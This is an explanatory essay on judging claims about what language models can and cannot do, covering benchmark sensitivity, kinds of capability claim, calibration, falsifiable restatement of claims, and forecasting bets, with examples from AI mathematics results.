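# How to judge public claims about what language models can and cannot do

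## What a capability claim is, and what it means to be overconfident about one

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do. Most such claims now concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and further training turns it into an assistant that can converse, write code or work through math problems. Companies make capability claims when they release models, researchers make them when they publish tests, and critics make them when they respond to either group.

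Confident claims of this sort have both overstated and understated what models can do. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder reported, the model had found existing research that the keeper of the problem list had missed. In July 2025 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, called a forecast of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year "pure fantasy". About a year later Fortune (2026) reported that an AI model had resolved a problem open since 1939, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November 2026.

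Weil was overclaiming, or saying that models can do more than the evidence supports, while Davis and Marcus were underclaiming, or saying that they can do less. Both charges assume some agreement on what a capability is. The term is best defined narrowly, as something a given model, with given settings and tools, does reliably enough for a stated purpose.

### How testing works

A test begins with a prompt, the text the tester gives the model. It contains the question and often instructions on the form of the answer, or a few solved examples of the same task. The tester also chooses settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers, and decides whether it may use tools, such as web search or code execution. For tasks with many steps, the tester adds a scaffold, a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds back the results. Models usually generate text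 with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and the tester has to decide how many attempts to allow and how to count them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right.

All of these choices can change the score, including some that may seem like clerical details. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) examines eight of them, including the number of solved examples and the wording of the prompt. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same set of responses scored from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on which of three rules a program used to extract the final answer from the model's text.

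*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, gives a sense of how large such effects usually are. Its researchers put the same questions to ten models with no examples, with four examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The median model's score moved by 7 percentage points, and the most sensitive model's by 40. They also compared two ways of marking multiple-choice questions, and the choice of method reversed the order of two models, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6. When the researchers ranked the options by the probability the model assigned to each, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2%. When the models had to write out an answer, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% and Qwen3.6 scored 85.9%.

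A model's score also depends on its scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. When the researchers repeated one of their tests with nothing changed, the score went from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. On a test that small, a two-task lead for one model over another is weak evidence that it is more capable.

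Testers use the word elicitation for the prompts, tools, reasoning time and repeated attempts that bring out a model's best performance. Davis and Marcus reported an example in the post that contains the "pure fantasy" remark. In one group's test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Two other researchers then got the same model to answer five of the six problems correctly, with a multi-step procedure and hints on two of the problems.

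### Why new abilities are hard to describe at first

When an ability is new, few people have tested it, and sometimes nobody outside the company can. After OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Davis and Marcus listed what outsiders did not know: how the companies had trained the systems, whether the results would carry over to other kinds of problem, what each solution had cost, and what the systems had done with the sixth problem, which both failed to solve. Outsiders were in a similar position in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, in Quanta Magazine, reports that the work came from 10,000 AI agents running on a model that the public could not use. Outsiders could study the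 proof, but they could not find out what else the model could do or how often it failed.

Performance is also uneven across tasks that look alike to a person. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis in a basket were rather small, and several models did much worse. A teacher can infer from one sum that a pupil will manage the next, but the same inference about a model is risky. It is also risky to infer from a model's failure on an easy problem that it will fail on a much harder one. This unevenness may persist even in the most capable models. After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raised the possibility that models can solve the toughest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

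Several companies each release an improved model every few months, so a new one appears every few weeks. A careful study takes longer than that, so by the time people read it, the best available model is a different one. The findings stay true of the models tested, but readers tend to apply them to "AI" in general.

### Four kinds of claim

"AI can do this" and "AI can't do this" cover at least four claims: that a model has done it once, that a model does it reliably, that models can't do it now, and that they could never do it. Evidence that settles one of these may have almost no bearing on another.

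A "has done once" claim requires one checked success and a true account of how it came about. The News International reported a clear case in *AI cracks two-decade-old math problem, shocks mathematician*, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved a problem that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had worked on for nearly 20 years, succeeding in one of 11 attempts. The Riemann proof met a stricter standard. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that two independent groups confirmed it within a day. Weil's announcement did not meet even the "has done once" standard, because GPT-5 had looked up existing solutions.

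A "does reliably" claim needs a success rate that counts failures as well as successes, over many attempts and varied tasks in conditions like those of real use. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. When *p* is 70% and *k* is 5, these chances are 99.8% and 17%. A company could truthfully publish either figure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) documents this gap in AI agents and finds that reliability has lagged behind capability. Larger models were often less consistent from run to run than smaller ones, though they generally did better on other aspects of reliability.

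How reliable a system needs to be depends on its purpose. One success in 11 is enough for an open mathematical problem, because a proof only has to be found and checked once, but that rate would disqualify a system that pays invoices.

The claim that models "cannot at present" do something is harder to support than it looks, because it rests on failed attempts. If GPT-5.4's true success rate on Naskręcki's problem was one in 11, a tester who made 11 attempts would have seen only failures about 35% of the time, and might well have reported that the model could not do it. Supporting such a claim therefore takes many attempts, serious elicitation and the strongest models available, and the claim should include a date. In August 2026 Scientific American wrote that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came three months later. Anyone who read the August statement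 as a forecast was badly misled, although the proof does not show that the statement was wrong when it was written.

A claim that models "could never" do something covers models nobody has built as well as those already tested. No number of failed tests can establish it, and one success refutes it, so it needs an argument from principle. The mathematician Alain Connes said in 2000 that the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million dollars on each, were "totally inaccessible to computers". Mint, in *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, set that remark beside the Navier-Stokes result, which took OpenAI's system 88 hours. Other claims of this kind are difficult to refute because of their wording. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022, as The Yale Review recalls, that a system trained on language alone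 "will never approximate human intelligence". Today's chatbots also learn from human ratings of their answers, and nobody has defined what would count as approximating human intelligence, so no success by a current system would force LeCun and Browning to concede.

Nicholas Carlini (2025) points out in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that physical laws explain why no tower or balloon will ever reach the moon, but nobody has found such a law for language models. People have instead proposed limits that models later partly overcame. One was that a model can only reason a fixed number of steps ahead, which overlooked that it can write out intermediate steps and build on them. Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance the result that would change their mind. He also accepts that the burden of proof is on whoever says a machine will do everything a person can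 do, and that the lack of a known barrier does not show that there is none. He still expects some obstacle but says he has no idea what it will be.

### Calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

A person can be very confident without being overconfident, as long as they are right as often as they expect to be. Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often their predictions come true. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts about AI and gives each an 80% chance. If about eight come true, the forecaster is well calibrated. If only five do, the forecaster was probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 3% of the time. If all ten come true, the forecaster may have been too cautious, though a well-calibrated person would get all ten right by luck about one time in nine.

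A single forecast reveals much less. The writer Benjamin Todd had put the chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027 at 7%. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) calls that estimate "woefully off". It may have been too low, but things with a 7% chance do happen, and only a record of many such estimates could show whether Todd's were too low. Calling something "pure fantasy" leaves no room for it to happen. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced the same month, was also sceptical, saying that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Litt named the obstacles, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of them might soon be overcome or might already have been. The proof arrived 16 months later, and Litt's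 comment holds up far better than "pure fantasy" because it allowed for that possibility.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Don Moore and Paul Healy, 2008) separates three errors that psychologists call "overconfidence." Overestimation is rating one's performance too highly, as when a student who got three quiz questions right thinks they got five. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to others, as when a student expects the best mark in the class but half the class does better. Overprecision is being too sure that one knows the truth. Researchers measure it by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. The right answer falls inside those ranges less than half the time.

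Of the three kinds of overconfidence, overprecision matters most when judging claims about models. Developers' boasts can resemble the other two, but someone judging a claim about a model is not rating their own performance. The main risk is considering too narrow a range of possibilities, which a sceptic can do as easily as an enthusiast. Overprecision is also the most persistent of the three. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones. Overprecision does not reverse in this way, so widening one's range is usually sound advice. Their evidence comes from quizzes and general knowledge, but Todd's record looks similar. Two of Todd's five formal forecasts missed because progress was faster than the ranges allowed for. Todd also estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics,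 by the end of 2026, and by September the score was 94%.

A person who is unsure what a model can do can still give a range of estimates, even a wide one. The range can be fairly narrow where someone has tested a named model on a stated task, and it should widen as the claim extends to other tasks and later years. In 2025 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *No One Knows Anything About AI*, compared a chief executive's claim that AI tools had cut programming tasks from days to an hour with a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. He concluded that the technology was too new for anyone to understand. That conclusion is too sweeping, because the two reports concerned different people and different work, so both could be true.

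Turning evidence into a probability requires a base rate and a likelihood ratio. A base rate is how often similar claims have turned out true or similar events have happened. If 12 of the last 20 announcements of one kind held up, the next one has a 60% chance of holding up, before anyone looks at its details. A likelihood ratio is how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If a company would show a demonstration in 90% of the cases where its claim was true and 45% of those where it was false, the demonstration has a likelihood ratio of only two.

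Judging a claim follows a fixed order. An evaluator first restates the claim so that it could turn out false, and checks whether the people arguing over it disagree about facts, words or confidence. The evaluator then looks up how earlier claims of the same kind fared before weighing the reported failures and successes, and keeps what a model can do separate from what happens when people use it. The evaluator puts a probability on the claim only after these steps, then arranges for someone to score it and reports the result as strongly as the evidence allows.

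## Restate the claim so that it could be found false

The first step in judging a claim about a language model is to restate it so that some possible result would count against it. Without this step, two people can agree on every published test score and still disagree about whether language models understand language, because neither has said what a model without understanding would do differently. The step often looks unnecessary because the claim is phrased like a simple observation. "The model understands the question" has the same form as "the kettle is hot", although experts dispute it.

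### How a judgement comes to read as a description

Often a single word borrowed from human psychology makes a claim hard to test. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked his fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to show, and may mislead himself and others. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics, a mnemonic being a label that helps programmers remember what a piece of code is for. He suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same idea, repeats one of his examples, in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the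 programmer renames the second label G1073, the program works exactly as before, but the link no longer looks like knowledge about happiness.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found the habit still common 45 years later. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes an IBM executive who said the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and the lead researcher on the Go program AlphaGo, who said it was only towards the end of a match that the program "thought it would win". Engineers may use such words as shorthand, but Mitchell objects that the public takes them literally and that they can also shape how experts think about their own systems. She extends McDermott's term to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. The RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset, for example, tests a narrow version of reading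 comprehension, and a model can sometimes score well on such a test by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

The words now in dispute are "reasoning" and "thinking". Companies sell "reasoning models", which produce a long stretch of text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) applies McDermott's term to this whole vocabulary. Mitchell told the magazine that the method improves accuracy, but that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. In one experiment, researchers replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. In another, strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. "Reasoning model" thus combines two claims: that these models solve problems people need reasoning to solve, for which the evidence is strong,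 and that the text records how they do it, for which the evidence is weak.

Mitchell returned to vocabulary in The Yale Review, tracing the problem to the name "artificial intelligence". Two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had preferred "complex information processing". The choice still has consequences. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, an argument nobody could make for a library. McDermott expected people in other fields to have faults as bad as those of AI researchers, and critics of AI do use loaded names of their own, such as "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids". His renaming test works on these too. A critic who calls the system G0034 can no longer use its name to dismiss it.

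Other claims become too broad because nobody says how many models they cover. The journal Nature reported that "AI systems" nearly match or exceed human performance in tasks including reading comprehension. Claims about failure can also be too broad. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that a prize-winning 2020 paper described the behaviour of "current deep learning systems" as unpredictable, based on a 2017 study of much weaker systems. "Language models fail at this" could mean that every model always fails, that most models often fail, or that three particular models failed when someone tested them. A single success refutes the first reading but not the third, so a speaker can assert the first and, when challenged, defend only the third.

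A forecast can also be worded as a description. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy had revealed "the embryo of an electronic computer" that it expected to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The machine was an early neural network, and whether it was an embryo depended on what it would grow into. Calling something a "first step" is also a forecast. IBM called Watson a first step, and OpenAI's GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term coined by the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that people claim abilities for models because the claims might eventually come true, which he called investment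 rather than science.

Some claims that look like findings are definitions. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* argues, under the heading "LLMs Cannot Think", that calling models thinkers would stretch the word to cover whatever they produce. This is a decision about how to use "think", so no experiment could reverse it. Optimists do the same with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts, includes Victor Taelin's prediction of AGI by the end of 2025. Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as Taelin does. The forecast failed, and anyone could check it because Taelin had stated the definition. But if it had succeeded, it would have shown only that an algorithm matched one programmer at one skill.

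Finally, a paper's title reaches more people than its results do. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles passed a certain level of complexity, and called their paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accept the collapse as a compelling finding but dispute the conclusion, which they attribute to artefacts of the experiment. Someone who knew only the title would not guess that both sides accept the collapse. Headline writers have exaggerated in the other direction. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on a language benchmark, one wrote that it had "outperformed humans in natural-language understanding".

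### What Bender and Koller's argument does and does not predict

A claim can differ greatly from the argument used to support it, as one argument about meaning shows. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as the letters of a text. By meaning they mean the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only one side of that relation, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn it, whatever the system's size or design.

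Bender and Koller illustrated the point with an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts off one speaker and replies in their place. It can keep up small talk. But when the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, or asks for help against a bear, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to give itself away because it has no experience of coconuts or bears.

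Bowman finds the central argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning", though not all. If meaning is a relation to something outside language, a system that only handles language has no access to it. Oddly, a translation program that built a detailed model of the world from text and consulted it for every sentence would still, under this definition, be translating without reference to meaning, even if its translations were perfect. The argument alone therefore supports no prediction about tasks where both input and output are text, and no strong prediction about models that train on pictures as well as text. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) makes clear that systems that deal only with form fail to understand by definition.

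Bender and Koller also made predictions about behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads the octopus story as predicting that harder questions must eventually expose the octopus. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* notes that this prediction is weak, because it holds only that the system would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, and a model could pass a thousand tests without refuting that. Bender and Koller made a stronger prediction in an appendix. After GPT-2, an early language model, failed at simple arithmetic, they wrote that such arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained purely on text. The writer Gwern Branwen then gave some of their prompts to GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right. After some coaxing, GPT-3 also produced reasonable advice about the bear, but *To Dissect an Octopus* gives that success little weight because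 the training data almost certainly included published advice on bears.

Later papers cited the argument as though it were a test result. Bowman quotes Utama and colleagues (2020), who cited it to support the claim that language models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in the data. A thought experiment cannot establish how particular models behave. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) cited it as showing that models cannot learn meaning from form, then used this to justify a new regularisation technique, an adjustment to the training process. Their model still trained on form alone, so the adjustment could help only if the problem was not the one Bender and Koller described.

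Other replies question the definition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that critics treat "understanding" and "meaning" as if each named a single thing, and asks about an octopus that has listened to all the world's web traffic for 20 years. *To Dissect an Octopus* imagines one that has worked out where every colour word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and washed-out to saturated, without knowing what those scales describe. When it comes ashore and someone shows it what light, warm and saturated look like, it can pick out lavender, which nobody has ever shown it. The essay concludes that the octopus learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

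If that is right, text could supply most of what a system needs to know about meaning, and very little contact with the world could supply the rest. Some philosophers go further and hold that a model's internal structure might represent the world by matching the world's structure, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that text already carries implicit grounding, citing similarities between what systems learn separately from text, images, sound and brain signals. A defender of the claim can accept those similarities and still insist that a matching structure is not the relation to the world that the definition requires. The disagreement is then about how to define the word, so further measurements will not settle it.

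People who object to saying that models "understand" have practical reasons. Bender and Koller wrote partly because loose talk of "understanding" in research papers was feeding hype in the press. *To Dissect an Octopus* adds a reason that matters to anyone who uses a model. A model trained on text absorbs what people commonly write, including encyclopedia entries, popular beliefs and news reports. These overlap heavily with the facts, but nothing in the training gives the facts special status. Whoever builds a product on the model must supply the standard of truth, and a customer who hears that the model "understands" may assume that someone already has. The worry is reasonable, and it can be restated without the disputed word as a claim that could be found false, such as that a given model repeats common misconceptions in more than 5% of its answers to a fixed set of questions.

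### A form for rewriting claims

A test could contradict most claims about models if they specified seven things: the model and version, the settings and tools, the set of tasks, the success threshold, what the model is being compared with, the date, and who judges the result. If the speaker can't specify one of these, the claim was usually vague on that point.

The threshold for success can determine the verdict by itself. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake is 0.999^1023, or about 36%. A tester would call this model nearly perfect from its single moves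 but report that it usually fails at whole puzzles.

The comparison in a claim also needs to be specific. Mitchell notes that the "human performance" in many language benchmarks came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. On those benchmarks, "better than humans" means better than those workers at that task.

Both claims below are common but too vague to test. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) shows why the first never gets settled. Its abstract reports both remarkable reasoning capabilities and significant failures in seemingly simple scenarios, so either side could quote it. The second claim is a stock description of current systems, according to The Yale Review.

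| Entry | "Language models cannot reason" | "AI works at PhD level" |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-5.5 | One model, which the company making the claim names before anyone picks the tasks |
| Settings and tools | Longest reasoning time on offer; no web search or code execution | Web search, code execution and the software the students use; no human help |
| Set of tasks | Tower of Hanoi with ten disks; the prompt gives the rules, and the names of pegs and disks change each time | 40 unpublished research tasks from one chemistry department, each of which took a doctoral student one to five days |
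| Success threshold | The claim is false if the model gives a complete, legal solution in at least 90 of 100 attempts | The claim is false if graders rate the model's work at least equal to the student's on fewer than 20 tasks |
| Comparison | 50 adults with pencil and paper and the same rules | Third-year doctoral students doing the same tasks |
| Date | Tests in January 2027 | Work handed in by March 31, 2027 |
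| Who decides | A program that checks every move | Three chemists from other universities who do not know which work is the model's; the majority rules |

The first rewrite would test a point on which the two sides disagree. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. The comparison with people matters here too, because few adults could write out more than a thousand moves without a mistake. If nearly all of them fail, the model's failure is weak evidence of anything specific to machines.

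But the restated claim is much narrower. It covers one puzzle, and "cannot" has become "did not, in January". It also leaves out how the model reaches its answer, which is the whole issue for some critics. A model could pass by recalling a solution from its training data, but Mitchell wants right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust models in fields where answers are hard to check. A second claim can address part of this, for example "replacing the model's written steps with irrelevant text lowers its accuracy by at least ten points". Tal Linzen, who studies language models at New York University and Google, would lose less by the restatement, because he wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

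The second rewrite leaves out the independence that a doctorate implies, since students also choose their questions and pursue them for years. It also leaves out the related skills that people infer from the degree. An employer can assume that a chemist with a PhD reads graphs and notices when a result makes no sense, but can't assume the same of a model, given the unevenness that The Yale Review describes. An examination would be a worse substitute than the 40 tasks, because examiners assume that candidates have not memorised large parts of the internet. The claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT is "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world" has a similar problem. It names a comparison group, but according to Mitchell such comparisons rest on benchmarks, not on long assessments in real clinics.

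The original speaker should be able to accept the restated claim, and working out what they meant can require checking their other statements. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" precise enough to prove true or false, and has to work out what that term means from several of the company's statements. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better if the company had also said what should happen along the way.

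### Resolution criteria and how they fail

A claim about the future needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether the forecast was right. *2025 in AI predictions* includes two forecasts that show why. Elon Musk predicted that in 2025 AI would "probably be smarter than any single human". The scorer rated this "mostly false" and added that uneven capabilities made it hard to evaluate. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. This was easy to score as false. An AI system did solve one in September 2026, but that doesn't count as a success for McLau's forecast because he had specified 2025.

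Careful questions can also go wrong. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the year ahead from 421 people. One question was whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its own models for persuasion, the power to change people's minds, from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. According to an analysis of the survey by Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025, so the question had no answer. The criteria depended on a rating that OpenAI was free to drop. A fallback clause would have helped, for example one naming outsiders to apply the old definition if OpenAI stopped doing so.

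In the same survey, forecasters gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to high, and it did. A model could qualify either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that novel threats were unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but the second condition was enough.

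The survey asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning their rate of sales at that time scaled up to a year. It gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI checked the effect of the outdated baseline and found that it made the forecasts somewhat worse, but that most of the error came from underestimating growth. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion.

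Answers to a clear question can still be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys several hundred experts and experienced forecasters about AI for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

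That was a mistake, because a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is 70% sure of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% if it does not. That expert should answer 59%, which is 0.7 × 80 plus 0.3 × 10. Another expert, certain that progress will be moderate but that 59% of the panel will misjudge it as rapid, would give the same answer despite disagreeing about the future. Outside readers pointed out the problem in November 2025. They added that "best match" is weaker than "will happen", since reality can resemble one scenario more than the others without fitting it well. The institute has since corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

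### Public bets

A bet forces two people who disagree to agree on wording, since each stands to lose money over a vague term. Gary Marcus, the sceptic who dismissed talk of AI "world-class mathematicians", made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI systems can perform eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. An update to the post explains that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters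 at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance.

The bet has a deadline, a threshold and a panel of judges, which most public disputes about AI lack, but some of its wording will be hard for the judges to apply. One task is to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. The Riemann proof came in such a form, but it was new rather than taken from the literature, and one success doesn't show that a system can convert any proof the judges might choose. They will have to decide how many proofs to try and how many failures to allow. It is also unclear whether one system must perform all eight tasks or several may share them. Marcus specified a "single system" in a later forecast about the same tasks.

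*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records an older bet on slow AI progress, with tighter terms. One milestone is a robot that washes dishes and puts them away without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time an average person takes. But even a strictly worded claim can't be settled until someone finds out what happened. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on one forecaster's predictions, considers whether AI can make a certain kind of computer game from a single paragraph of instructions. Two AI models, Sol and Fable, judged that it probably could, and pointed to games whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most of those games had taken much more human work than writing one paragraph.

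Precise criteria can also fail to match the word they are meant to define. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bets Marcus (a different Marcus) that there will be a crash by the end of 2026, with $5,000 staked against $25,000. A crash means that at least two of three revenue figures fall below a set level: $1.6 billion a year for OpenAI, $400 million a year for Anthropic, and $8.5 billion in a quarter for the data centre business of the chip maker Nvidia. Anyone can check these numbers, but OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $5.5 billion a year at the end of 2024, so its revenue would have to fall by more than two thirds from that level. Share prices do not count, so investors could lose half their money in what newspapers called a crash, and Remmelt could still lose the bet.

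## Find out whether sceptics and builders disagree about facts, words or confidence

Once a claim is specific enough to be found false, the people arguing over it often agree on more than they expected. In the dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments, both sides accepted that accuracy collapsed on the harder puzzles but disagreed about the cause. In many disputes between sceptics and builders (people who make AI systems or share their makers' hopes), the two sides similarly seem to accept the same results but differ in how sure they are of what follows. In such disputes, an evaluator should ask what each side expects to happen next instead of looking for the side with the wrong facts, because there may not be one.

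Whether someone counts as a sceptic depends on who they are compared with. Carlini wrote that the same opinions made him the naysayer among San Francisco's alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems safe, and the crazy one among ordinary programmers.

### Where the two sides accept the same results

The clearest example comes from theoretical computer science. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts believe it can't, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of an algebraic version of the conjecture on the same day in November. Researchers had regarded that version as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. A day after that post, Aaronson wrote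 that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Lance Fortnow (December 2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, also believes that P ≠ NP, but sees no good approach to a proof and doesn't expect one in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

The two men agree on the answer but disagree about how near the proof is. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) contains one likely reason. OpenAI had just proved a lower bound on the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices (square tables of numbers), which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Someone who thought the two problems were about equally hard has more reason to expect a proof of P ≠ NP sooner than they did before the result than someone who thought P ≠ NP was far harder. Neither man gave a probability, so it is hard to tell how much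 they disagree.

The best possible method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω steps. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2, but the same proof showed that it is 9/4. He had doubted them, though he had no strong argument for any other value.

People who accept the same result also disagree about how far it carries over to other work. After the Riemann proof, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can reliably test, including building better AI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the argument in full in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Understanding AI also accepts the proof, but suggests that such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

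Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil have a similar disagreement about benchmarks. Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put the median date for artificial general intelligence at around 2031, while Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, they differ crucially on how well benchmark scores indicate progress towards it. Two people could therefore make identical forecasts of next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. A year of scores can do little to settle such a disagreement. In Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 forecasting survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later.

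But in the same survey, people who expected such machines sooner also tended to forecast higher scores. Lifland and Erdil show only that a dispute can be mostly about interpretation.

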